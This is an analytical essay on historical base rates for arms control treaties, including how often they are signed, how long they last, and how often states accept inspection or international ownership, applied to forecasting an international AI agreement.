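A feat that nobody has achieved in ten attempts may still be possible, so its estimated probability should be above zero. For past inventions, none of which has caused human extinction, Freitas-Groff used a standard correction that adds half a success and half a failure to the count. With this correction, ten failures in ten attempts give 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%. An older rule adds a whole success and a whole failure, which gives 8.3%. The record alone doesn't show which rule is better, so a forecast for an unprecedented feat always depends partly on which one is used.

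### The cases nobody recorded

Suppose rival powers have signed ten treaties limiting a weapon and kept eight of them. Ten more negotiations collapsed, and in another twenty arms races nobody proposed a treaty. The success rate is 8 in 10 (80%) for signed treaties, 8 in 20 (40%) for negotiations, and 8 in 40 (20%) for arms races. The right rate for a plan depends on which of these stages it starts from. For a plan that starts from today's race between AI developers, it is something like the 20%, but anyone who works from a database of treaties will get the 80%.

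Arms races without negotiations are the hardest to classify. In some, nobody proposed a treaty because it was obviously hopeless, and leaving those cases out makes treaties look easier to reach than they are. In others, neither side wanted a treaty, and counting those as failures makes treaties look harder to reach. A reasonable compromise is to include a case only if at least one government had a serious reason to want a limit.

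Even a perfect list of negotiations would leave a subtler bias, because states choose which treaties to sign. Many scholars of international law had found that states generally keep their agreements even with little enforcement. They attributed most violations to vague wording or weak administrative capacity, and recommended help and transparency over punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that most treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway.

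One analogy compares treaties to school concerts. A school board member counts the wrong notes played by orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. The counts are about the same, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts without also allowing for the difficulty of the music.

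For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is depth, which Downs and his co-authors define as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They show why depth matters with an example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both would gain from a joint cut, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating, and the only deterrent is the threat that the other will raise its tariffs again. A threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. A cut of about 37% needs the threat of permanently high tariffs, and no threat of this kind can sustain a deeper cut.

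A halt to frontier AI development would require a very deep treaty, since AI companies are spending heavily to do the opposite. The good compliance record of treaties in general is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with this one. Downs and colleagues said there was very little evidence of deep cooperation without better enforcement, but they did not show that deep treaties fail.

A forecaster can partly correct for this by estimating the depth of each past treaty. Downs and his co-authors suggest comparing a treaty's terms with conditions when states signed it, or with the earlier trend, though they admit that both measures are crude. The correction could remove some of the most encouraging cases. If Leicht is right that by 1922 Britain and the United States each had their own reasons to stop building ships, the Washington Naval Treaty was shallower than it looks, and it is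 weaker evidence about whether two governments would stop a race that both can still afford.

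## How often have rival powers limited their weapons, and for how long?

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the battleships of five powers and lasted until the end of 1936. A forecaster using it as a precedent for AI needs to know how often rivals sign such limits, how long the limits last, whether the parties obey them, and whether they do any good. These questions need separate answers because a treaty can succeed on one and fail on the others.

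### How rare limits are

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arms control "exceedingly rare historically", but they measure military spending rather than counting agreements. They calculate that three arms races account for almost 40% of world arms spending in the past two centuries: the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Spending was that high even though rivals signed arms limits during the last two.

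*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or one every 17 months, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. Most of them date from the second half of the twentieth century. The definition is broad enough to include the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on Germany, as well as demilitarised zones and agreements between countries on fairly good terms. The total depends a lot on who is counting, and the Alva Myrdal Centre counts 128 agreements since 1817.

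Neither total is a base rate, because nobody has listed the arms races that ended without an agreement.

### What inspectors would see

An arms race often leaves both sides roughly where they started, only poorer, so both could gain by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman argue that they don't agree because the inspections needed to verify a deal would reveal too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it isn't cheating by allowing inspections.

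The argument uses a model in which one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a secret weapons programme costs 2 units a year and has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, and that success would leave the cheat 100 units better off than an open arms race would. A year of cheating is then worth 10% of 100, minus 2, or 8 units.

The treaty saves the two sides 20 units compared with a race, and the most the watching state can offer the other to preserve it is the whole saving. A state that cheats loses those 20 units if its programme succeeds, because the new weapon is then obvious, or if the programme fails and the other side detects it. A year of cheating is worth 8 units, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing the 20 reaches 8 in 20, or 40%. That requires monitoring to catch at least a third of failed programmes. If the weapon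 is worth 200 units instead of 100, a year of cheating is worth 18, and monitoring has to catch 89% of failed programmes.

Now suppose that monitoring more than 60% reliable would expose so many weaknesses that the watching state would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the treaty. A treaty on the less valuable weapon is still possible if monitoring is between 33% and 60% reliable, but no level of monitoring satisfies both sides for the more valuable weapon. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The model implies that without it, the two sides can always find a deal, however tempting the weapon.

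Between the world wars, the powers capped large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count without inspectors. A factory making civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so checking a limit on aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused. Britain's stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want to reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British guarantee.

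During the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the SALT I agreement capped missile launchers in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which by then let each side count the other's silos. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in 1983, when the United States was demanding inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, since it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access. The two sides reached an agreement in 1987 after settling for inspectors at one factory in each country, and the Americans devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of any other missile.

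Iraq's resistance to weapons inspections had serious consequences. The country had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors' visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while backing plots against him, so he had good reason to fear these visits. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

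These cases show that the trade-off can block a deal, but not how often it is the main reason deals fail. Some critics of arms control think the real obstacle is that rivals want opposite things. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its adversaries want to overturn it, which makes meaningful agreements impossible. "Impossible" is too strong, given that the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the 1987 treaty, more than twice as many as the United States. But a government that expects to win an arms race may have little interest in ending it. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state bent on superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through a favourable treaty. That argument works in a model, but in practice the rival would also have to agree to the treaty.

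### How often negotiations succeed

Coe and Vaynman's article and its appendix describe 14 attempts at a limit in enough detail to classify. Six succeeded:

- large warships in 1922
- the demilitarisation of Antarctica in 1959
- the partial nuclear test ban of 1963
- SALT I in 1972
- intermediate-range missiles in 1987
- chemical weapons in 1993

The eight failures were the interwar proposals on armies and on aircraft, general disarmament in the 1950s, a 1955 American proposal for mutual surveillance flights, a 1957 package to end nuclear tests and the production of bomb material, the 1964 freeze, the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, and Iraq. The success rate was 43%.

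This rate is probably too high for an AI plan. Antarctica and Iraq should be excluded, because nobody was racing to arm Antarctica and Iraq was too weak to count as a rival power. The partial test ban let both superpowers keep testing underground, so it counts as a failure for a plan that needs a race to slow down. That leaves 4 successes in 12, or 33%. Coe and Vaynman also picked some cases in pairs, matching a failure with a later success on the same weapon, which pushes the rate towards a half. In addition, all 14 cases reached a serious proposal. If there were another 12 races in which nobody proposed anything, the rate would fall to about 17%. A reasonable range for the chance that rivals agree on a limit, with no deadline, is therefore 15% to 45%.

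The type of technology is a reason to expect a lower rate of agreement for AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 kinds of weapon by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Agreements are least likely where the two versions look alike and the technology is widely used. Almost no weapons in this group, which includes drones and cyber weapons, are covered by a treaty.

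Vaynman and Volpe left semiconductors and high-performance computers out of the 24 because they aren't weapons, but say both would belong in the same group. States have never agreed to limit either, or even seriously considered it. Vaynman and Volpe warn against reading much into this, since states have had little to gain from limiting chips. People who propose a cap on AI chips think states now have more to gain.

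Technical progress could make AI agreements easier to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check how a data centre uses its chips without exposing its models or code, though many of the devices these methods need do not exist yet.

Political upheaval in a rival state can also raise the estimate. Vaynman argues that it makes agreements more likely, even if nobody can tell whether the new leaders are friendlier. A government that is sure its rival will cheat doesn't negotiate, but once it becomes unsure, a treaty with strict monitoring is worth the risk. If Vaynman is right, the chances of a US-China limit depend partly on events that no plan controls, such as a change of leadership in Beijing.

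### How long limits last

| Treaty | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | 13 | Japan withdrew |
| SALT I interim agreement (missile launchers) | 1972–1977 | 5 | Expired, though both sides kept to it until 1986 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | United States withdrew to build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | United States withdrew, citing a banned Russian missile |
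| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired, and New START replaced it 14 months later |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired, three years after Russia suspended its participation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970– | 57 | Still in force, though North Korea left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | 52 | Still in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997– | 30 | Still in force |

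The rough yearly rate at which agreements end is the number that ended divided by the total years all of them were in force. This rate varies a lot depending on which agreements are included.

| Treaties counted | Endings | Years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 6 | 248 | 2.4% |
| The three worldwide treaties | 0 | 139 | 0% |
| The six caps between rivals | 6 | 109 | 5.5% |
| The six caps, counting only withdrawals | 3 | 109 | 2.8% |
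| SALT I, START I and New START | 3 | 35 | 8.6% |
| The same three, treated as one arrangement with a break from 1986 to 1994 | 2 | 45 | 4.4% |

The worldwide treaties account for more than half of the years counted and none of the endings. They are a poor guide to a cap between AI rivals, because most of their members gave up weapons they didn't have. Leaving them out more than doubles the annual rate at which agreements ended.

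Treaties that expire are harder to judge. START I ended on schedule and a treaty with lower limits followed, so calling that a failure seems odd. But an expiry date lets each side leave without having to withdraw. New START was due to expire in February 2021. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSBA, describes extending it for five years without conditions as one of the Biden administration's first acts in national security. The United States and Russia did not extend it again.

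A fair range for the chance that a cap between rivals ends in any given year is 3% to 9%, which gives it roughly a 40% to 75% chance of lasting ten years. This range is based on only six endings, so even if the rows are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

All three withdrawals happened because a government had come to want something the treaty prohibited. Japan wanted a bigger fleet, the United States wanted missile defences, and Russia had built the banned missile. The pressure to break a cap on AI would probably grow every year, since better chips and algorithms would make breaking it more rewarding.

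### Whether the parties obey

The treaties that have lasted are the ones that members have broken most seriously. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the ban. Iraq, Libya and North Korea pursued nuclear weapons as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention against them. One reason is that each of these treaties has more than 180 members, any of which could cheat.

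All six caps between rivals have ended. In every case except the INF Treaty, the parties kept to the central limit for as long as the treaty was in force. Two of those five treaties had serious breaches of other terms. The Soviet Union built a large radar where the ABM Treaty forbade it, then admitted the breach and dismantled the radar, and Russia blocked inspections under New START. The compliance rate is therefore 50% (3 of 6) if those breaches count and 83% (5 of 6) if they don't. This rate covers only treaties that governments chose to sign, and as Downs and his co-authors pointed out, governments tend to sign what they already expect to keep.

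A treaty can also stay in force after one side has stopped complying. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. The history of the INF Treaty supports the complaint. The United States says Russia began testing the banned missile around 2008, but it did not accuse Russia publicly until 2014 or leave the treaty until 2019. By that account, both sides complied for only about 20 of the treaty's 31 years.

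### Bans on weapons that few states had

Many AI plans, such as the draft treaty on superintelligence, ask for a ban on something nobody has built yet. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) presents an initiative to get governments and AI firms to shape the technology before their options narrow. Comparable past cases are bans adopted before a weapon was in wide use.

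| Ban | In force from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping explosives from balloons | 1900 | Lapsed after five years |
| Projectiles that spread poison gas | 1900 | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | 1967 | Still in force |
| Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed | 1972 | Still in force |
| Altering the environment as a weapon, such as by making rain | 1978 | Still in force |
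| Lasers designed to blind people | 1998 | Still in force |

Bans on weapons that didn't exist yet have ended twice in a combined 210 years in force. That is about 1% a year, much lower than the rate for caps between rivals. The difference makes sense because a weapon that doesn't exist yet has no factories, no troops trained to use it and no general whose career depends on it.

But four of the six bans cover weapons that armed forces had little use for. A nuclear warhead in a silo is cheaper and easier to control than one in orbit. The laser ban covers only weapons designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to dazzle pilots or burn out sensors. The United States had tried seeding clouds over Vietnam to wash out supply routes with rain, but with little success.

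The two Hague declarations of 1899 that failed covered weapons that turned out to be useful. When the balloon ban was up for renewal in 1907, several great powers declined to join, and within a decade they were bombing each other's cities. The gas ban covered only projectiles, and Germany began the gas war in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders, which arguably didn't count. Both sides were soon firing gas shells.

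Even the ban on weapons in orbit has come under strain. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that entered orbit but came down before completing a lap, so it arguably did not break the ban. In 2024 the United States said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit.

The table also leaves out attempts that never produced a ban. The superpowers failed to ban missiles with multiple warheads before deploying them, their talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s produced no agreement, and talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, had produced no treaty by the end of 2025. With these three included, 6 of 9 attempts (67%) produced a ban, and 4 of 9 (44%) produced one that has held. The list of failures is surely incomplete, so both figures are too high.

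The 1915 case is the most worrying one for superintelligence. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI because they expect it to be useful, so a ban on its most powerful form would be more like a ban on poison gas or bombing than one on seabed missiles. A forecaster could reasonably start from the 44% and adjust well down. But a chemical weapon that works helps the army that has it, and if governments came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, including its builder, they would have much less reason to break the ban.

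### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Whether an arms limit succeeded depends on what the parties wanted from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability, and advantage over the other side. The Nixon administration pursued several at once in the ABM Treaty. The policy failed as disarmament, because both sides kept adding long-range nuclear warheads for more than a decade. It did better at keeping the balance stable, since neither side built a missile shield that might have tempted it to strike first. The Washington Naval Treaty and its successors cut spending on large warships for over a decade, but the powers kept racing in other weapons and then went to war.

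An AI treaty might need stricter compliance than a nuclear cap, which achieves most of its purpose at 95% compliance. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban think, the other countries' compliance would achieve very little once one country broke the ban.

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* is the closest thing to a scorecard for arms limits between rivals. It covers 22 agreements since the First World War and rates each from 0 to 1 according to how long it lasted, whether it is still in operation, and whether the parties went to war and why. Thirteen score 1, four score 0 and five fall in between.

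Most of the successes are demilitarised places, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic, or settlements after a war. Five cases are peacetime caps between great powers: the Washington and London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. None of the five gets full marks. The highest score is 0.6, for the INF Treaty, and two get zero.

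Some of the scores are generous. The 2008 plan that ended the war in Georgia gets full marks, although Russian troops never returned to their pre-war positions as it required. The ratings are also partly one researcher's judgement. Still, the gap between 0 in 5 for the caps and 13 in 17 for everything else is too wide to be explained by a few bad scores. Adding half a success and half a failure to the five caps, as Freitas-Groff did for inventions, gives 8%. The rate for all 22 agreements is 59%. The chance that a limit achieves its aim probably lies between these two figures, and nearer 8% if great powers are capping a weapon they still want. Agreements that last longer already score higher, so multiplying these rates by a survival rate would mark down short-lived agreements twice.

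Evidence from other kinds of treaty is also discouraging. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the ten-year project searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies measuring the effects of treaties. His team told the magazine Nautilus, for *Do international treaties work?*, that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

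The paper's title states that treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime matters and security did not. Treaties that had an effect did so more by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour than through slow legal processes.

This finding is weaker evidence about arms limits than it seems. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers usually compare countries that joined with countries that didn't, or the same countries before and after. That works for a human rights convention with 150 members but hardly for the ABM Treaty, which had two parties and no comparison group. Researchers may also fail to find an effect because the data are too noisy. The finding is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide AI convention would change much by itself,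 but it is a poor guide to a deal between the United States and China.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* finds that, of the design features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make the other kinds of treaty work better, and it recommends them to policymakers for that reason. States might accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, so enforcement may deserve less credit than it gets. But trade offers a plausible reason to believe the result. A country that breaks a trade agreement faces tariffs, which the countries it cheated can impose at little risk. If China or the United States broke a limit on AI, the other could impose sanctions or cut off chip supplies, but its strongest threat would be to restart the race that the treaty was meant to stop.

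## How often have states accepted inspection or international ownership?

Sanctions against a country that breaks a limit on AI work only if someone detects the breach. Spies and satellites could count battleships and missile silos from outside, but many AI governance plans would require governments to let inspectors in, and a few would require them to hand the technology over to an international body.

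### What 128 agreements contain

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements is the obvious place to start counting. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a second, larger version came out in June 2025. In April 2026 the centre gave about 60 professionals, junior researchers and students two days to work on it. One team, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements into four levels of oversight:

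- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** a state can raise a concern, but no binding procedure follows.
- **None.**

The largest group of agreements, nearly 40%, has no oversight. The article's heading applies the 40% to weapons and its text applies it to agreements, but the text is more likely right because the team classified agreements. The team counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

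Some of this two-day work can be checked against other papers that used the same data. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counted 99 verification mechanisms (separate provisions for checking compliance) in 31 agreements. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) found the same 99 mechanisms in 33 agreements. By either count, about a quarter of the 128 agreements have any verification.

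In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. International bodies run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall, so most of this inspection is not independent. The 4.9% rate for institutional inspectors in two-state treaties is 3 of the 61 mechanisms. It is a share of clauses, and since one treaty can contain several mechanisms, those three come from at most three treaties.

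Even a quarter may be too high. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using features such as the inspectors' access and whether a state can delay a visit. START I scored highest at 59, followed by New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (49). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, although it has no inspectors. If these are the same 31 agreements used to calculate the quarter, as seems likely, then some of the treaties counted as verified have no inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17, although it lets its main members inspect any station at any time. The large gap between the highest and lowest scores is believable, but small differences mean little.

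The count of zero for the 2000s also needs a qualification. The main nuclear treaty of that decade, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, did lack verification provisions, as NTI, an American nonprofit, points out. But the 2006 treaty making Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires IAEA inspections. In those years many states also accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access beyond the sites a state has declared. A count of new treaties misses these acceptances. New inspection arrangements between great powers did stop in the 2000s.

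Strict verification doesn't seem to deter states that have signed a treaty from ratifying it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of signatories that never ratified it. The weak trend was for treaties with more mechanisms to have a smaller share of such signatories. This is only partly reassuring, because before anyone signs, negotiators usually drop any inspection clause that one side can't accept.

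### Three inspections or seven

The test ban talks of the early 1960s are the best-documented example. Seismometers could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted | Inspections a year Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
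| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 0, in a ban that left out underground tests | 0 |

According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, when Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961, it complained that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". A year later, Khrushchev believed an American ambassador had hinted at two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963) explained in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the ambassador insisted the only number he had mentioned was between eight and ten. By April 1963, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, newspapers believed the West was offering a pool of 30 inspections over several years, or slightly more than four a year.

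The two sides were now one or two inspections apart. But on 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would allow none, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The superpowers later conducted more than a thousand tests underground.

The proposed quotas of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with. Daley (2026) stresses in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow wanted to agree on the quota before the procedures, while Washington and London thought they could not agree on a quota until they knew what an inspector would be allowed to do. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, came to think that Khrushchev wanted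 a treaty mainly to isolate China, which a ban without inspectors would do just as well.

A forecaster should count the 1963 outcome of the test ban talks as a refusal of inspection. The Soviet Union first offered to accept inspection on its own territory during those talks, in 1960, but did not accept it in a signed agreement until 1986.

### Inspectors at the missile bases

Once the superpowers accepted inspection, they used it heavily. Under the INF Treaty, 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every lorry that left. Under START I, inspectors kept a permanent watch on certain factories and could also visit suspicious sites at short notice. New START ended the expensive factory watch but allowed each side 18 inspections a year. By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying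 with New START Treaty* (2023). All of these took place before the pandemic stopped visits in March 2020, so the average was about 36 a year, the full quota for both sides.

Russia's refusal began in August 2022, though people often date it to 2023. The United States gave notice that month that it wanted to resume inspections, and the next day Russia exempted all of its facilities, blaming travel and visa restrictions on its own inspectors. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty the following February. NTI reported that he and the Russian foreign ministry argued that inspections could help Ukraine attack the inspected bases. The claim may have been a pretext, but it reflects the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it came eleven years after inspections began.

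Russia promised to stay within New START's limits. In its last declaration, in September 2022, it reported 1,549 deployed warheads, under a limit of 1,550. After that, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence, and the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying.

Four treaties capping weapons between great powers have included on-site inspection. Inspections ran their full term under the INF Treaty (13 years) and START I (15 years). Russia stopped them under the other two, after 15 years for the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and after nine for New START, if the pandemic pause counts as the end. So inspections under three of the four treaties lasted long enough for a plan that needs ten years of them.

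The IAEA's numbers are far larger, about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns that people writing about AI tend to confuse the IAEA's work with arms control. The IAEA monitors civilian nuclear industries, mostly in countries that have promised not to build a bomb, whereas arms control inspectors check that a rival is keeping to a limit on its forces. *Who Watches the Watchers*, a separate coding of the 128 agreements, similarly criticizes the Non-Proliferation Treaty for putting the burden of inspection on the states without nuclear weapons. The IAEA's record is therefore poor evidence that the United States or China would open an AI laboratory to foreign inspectors.

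### Inspections that nobody carried out

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a protocol to give the convention inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. No draft has come close to adoption since. AI companies also have trade secrets to protect. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) expect that governments will allow transparency about AI roughly in proportion to the risks they perceive.

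The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No government has asked for one since the convention took effect in 1997. Leklem and Maheshwari think this is because nobody wants to accuse a state with a great-power patron. Governments probably also fear embarrassment, since if inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and can expect a demand in return.

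Chennery and colleagues found 13 provisions for challenge verification in the database, 9 of them for international bodies to carry out. A forecaster counting clauses would record the Chemical Weapons Convention as a case of almost 200 states accepting inspection anywhere, while one counting actual challenge inspections would record zero.

### Did inspectors catch the cheats?

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* distinguishes three steps: collecting and analysing information, the political decision that a violation has occurred, and the response. Even if inspectors do the first step well, governments may not take the other two.

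| Case | Who exposed it first | What inspectors found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear programme | Intelligence and a defector, 1991 | Nothing before the Gulf War, most of the programme after it | Disarmament after defeat, then sanctions and, in 2003, an invasion over weapons that no longer existed |
| North Korea, plutonium | IAEA inspectors, 1992 | Samples that contradicted the official declaration | A deal in 1994 that later collapsed, and a bomb test in 2006 |
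| Iran, enrichment | An exiled opposition group, 2002 | Undeclared nuclear work | Sanctions, the 2015 deal, American withdrawal in 2018, and later air strikes |
| Libya, enrichment | Foreign intelligence, by 2003 | Confirmation after Libya had confessed | Libya gave up the equipment |
| Syria, reactor | Foreign intelligence, 2007 | Traces of uranium in the ruins | Israel had already bombed it |
| Syria, chemical weapons | Victims and journalists, from 2013 | Evidence that government forces had used them after joining the ban | Loss of voting rights in the treaty body |

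Routine inspection produced the first solid evidence in one of the five nuclear cases. In the other four, somebody else pointed to the problem and inspectors then confirmed it. The IAEA mostly checked sites that governments had declared, which would not include secret plants. A plan that relies on inspecting registered data centres would likewise not cover unregistered ones.

None of the five states had the Additional Protocol in force at the time, so this poor record is consistent with the finding of *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the strongest verification systems have had no known major failure. But the absence of known failures under the stronger system is partly a selection effect, since a government planning to build a secret reactor has good reason not to sign the protocol.

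The 20% could mislead in either direction. It leaves out cheating that nobody discovered and governments that never tried because they expected to be caught. In 1960 Kennedy feared that 10, 15 or 20 states would be able to make nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Only nine states have them now, and inspection may deserve some of the credit. AI Safety Fundamentals' compilation also credits alliances, export controls and sanctions, and nobody has separated the effects.

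Enforcement has a worse record than detection. War ended Iraq's programme and an air strike ended Syria's reactor, while Libya gave up its equipment after years of sanctions and secret talks. Inspectors detected signs of cheating in North Korea fourteen years before its first nuclear test, but the country still got the bomb. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria over chemical weapons. If the United States or China broke an AI treaty, it could use its own veto to protect itself.

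Inspectors who returned to Iraq in late 2002 found no revived weapons programme, but the invasion went ahead anyway. A government that expects an attack whatever the inspectors report has little reason to let them in.

### The Baruch Plan

Some AI plans go beyond inspection and would have a single international project own the most advanced systems. The closest precedent is the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under the United Nations.

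That March, a committee of officials and scientists had set out the idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. A UN Atomic Development Authority would own and operate every mine, refinery and reactor that produced bomb material, supply fuel to national power stations, and do its own research on weapons. The committee doubted that inspectors could stop a government from diverting material out of its own plants. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, finding one run by a government would prove cheating, whatever the plant was for.

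President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, and Baruch added two conditions. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans should destroy their bombs first, and that it would not give up the veto. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and by 1948 the talks had failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

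Historians disagree about whether better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. The veto was an obstacle, and so was the order of the steps, because whichever side moved first would be exposed if the other backed out. Soviet secrecy was another, because the authority's staff would have had to search the country for hidden mines and plants. But both governments behaved as if they expected failure. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll within weeks of Baruch's speech.

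The circumstances were unusually favourable. The compilation from AI Safety Fundamentals lists a recent and terrible war, a widespread belief that the next one would destroy cities, prominent scientists campaigning for control, and a United States with the influence to build new institutions. Its lesson is that radical schemes can win support even from sceptics, but that the support is fleeting. A failure under such good conditions should count as stronger evidence against similar plans than an ordinary failure. But only one of the two countries had the bomb, which made any sequence of steps lopsided. Two rivals with AI systems of similar strength might find it easier to give them up together.

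### What international bodies did get

Three organisations from the following decade are often cited as models. CERN, the European physics laboratory, opened in 1954. It owns its accelerators, and its members have kept paying for them. But its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Its founders were friendly countries that could not afford such a machine alone, and none of them gave up an advantage over the others by joining.

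Euratom, the nuclear community that six West European states set up in 1958, formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industries. But the members and their firms have the right to use the material as they like. Its founding treaty also exempts material meant for defence, and France, one of the six, tested a bomb in 1960.

The IAEA was first proposed as something closer to the Baruch Plan. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers donate uranium to an international agency, which would store it and lend it out for peaceful use. The agency opened in 1957, but governments preferred to trade nuclear material directly with each other, so the agency became an inspectorate instead. It later acquired a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan in case commercial supplies fail.

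France had proposed in 1932 that countries place their heavy bombers at the disposal of the League of Nations. With Baruch's and Eisenhower's, that makes three serious proposals for rival powers to hand a strategic technology to an international body, and none succeeded as proposed.

If states do create such a body, it has a fair chance of lasting. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that a little over 60% of about 560 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 had survived. CERN, Euratom and the IAEA are all about 70 years old. But organisations can survive without achieving much. Julia Gray, who studied international economic organisations, classed about half as functioning and nearly 40% as "zombies", which still exist but make little progress towards their goals. An AI authority could therefore count as surviving in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data without doing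 what the plan requires.
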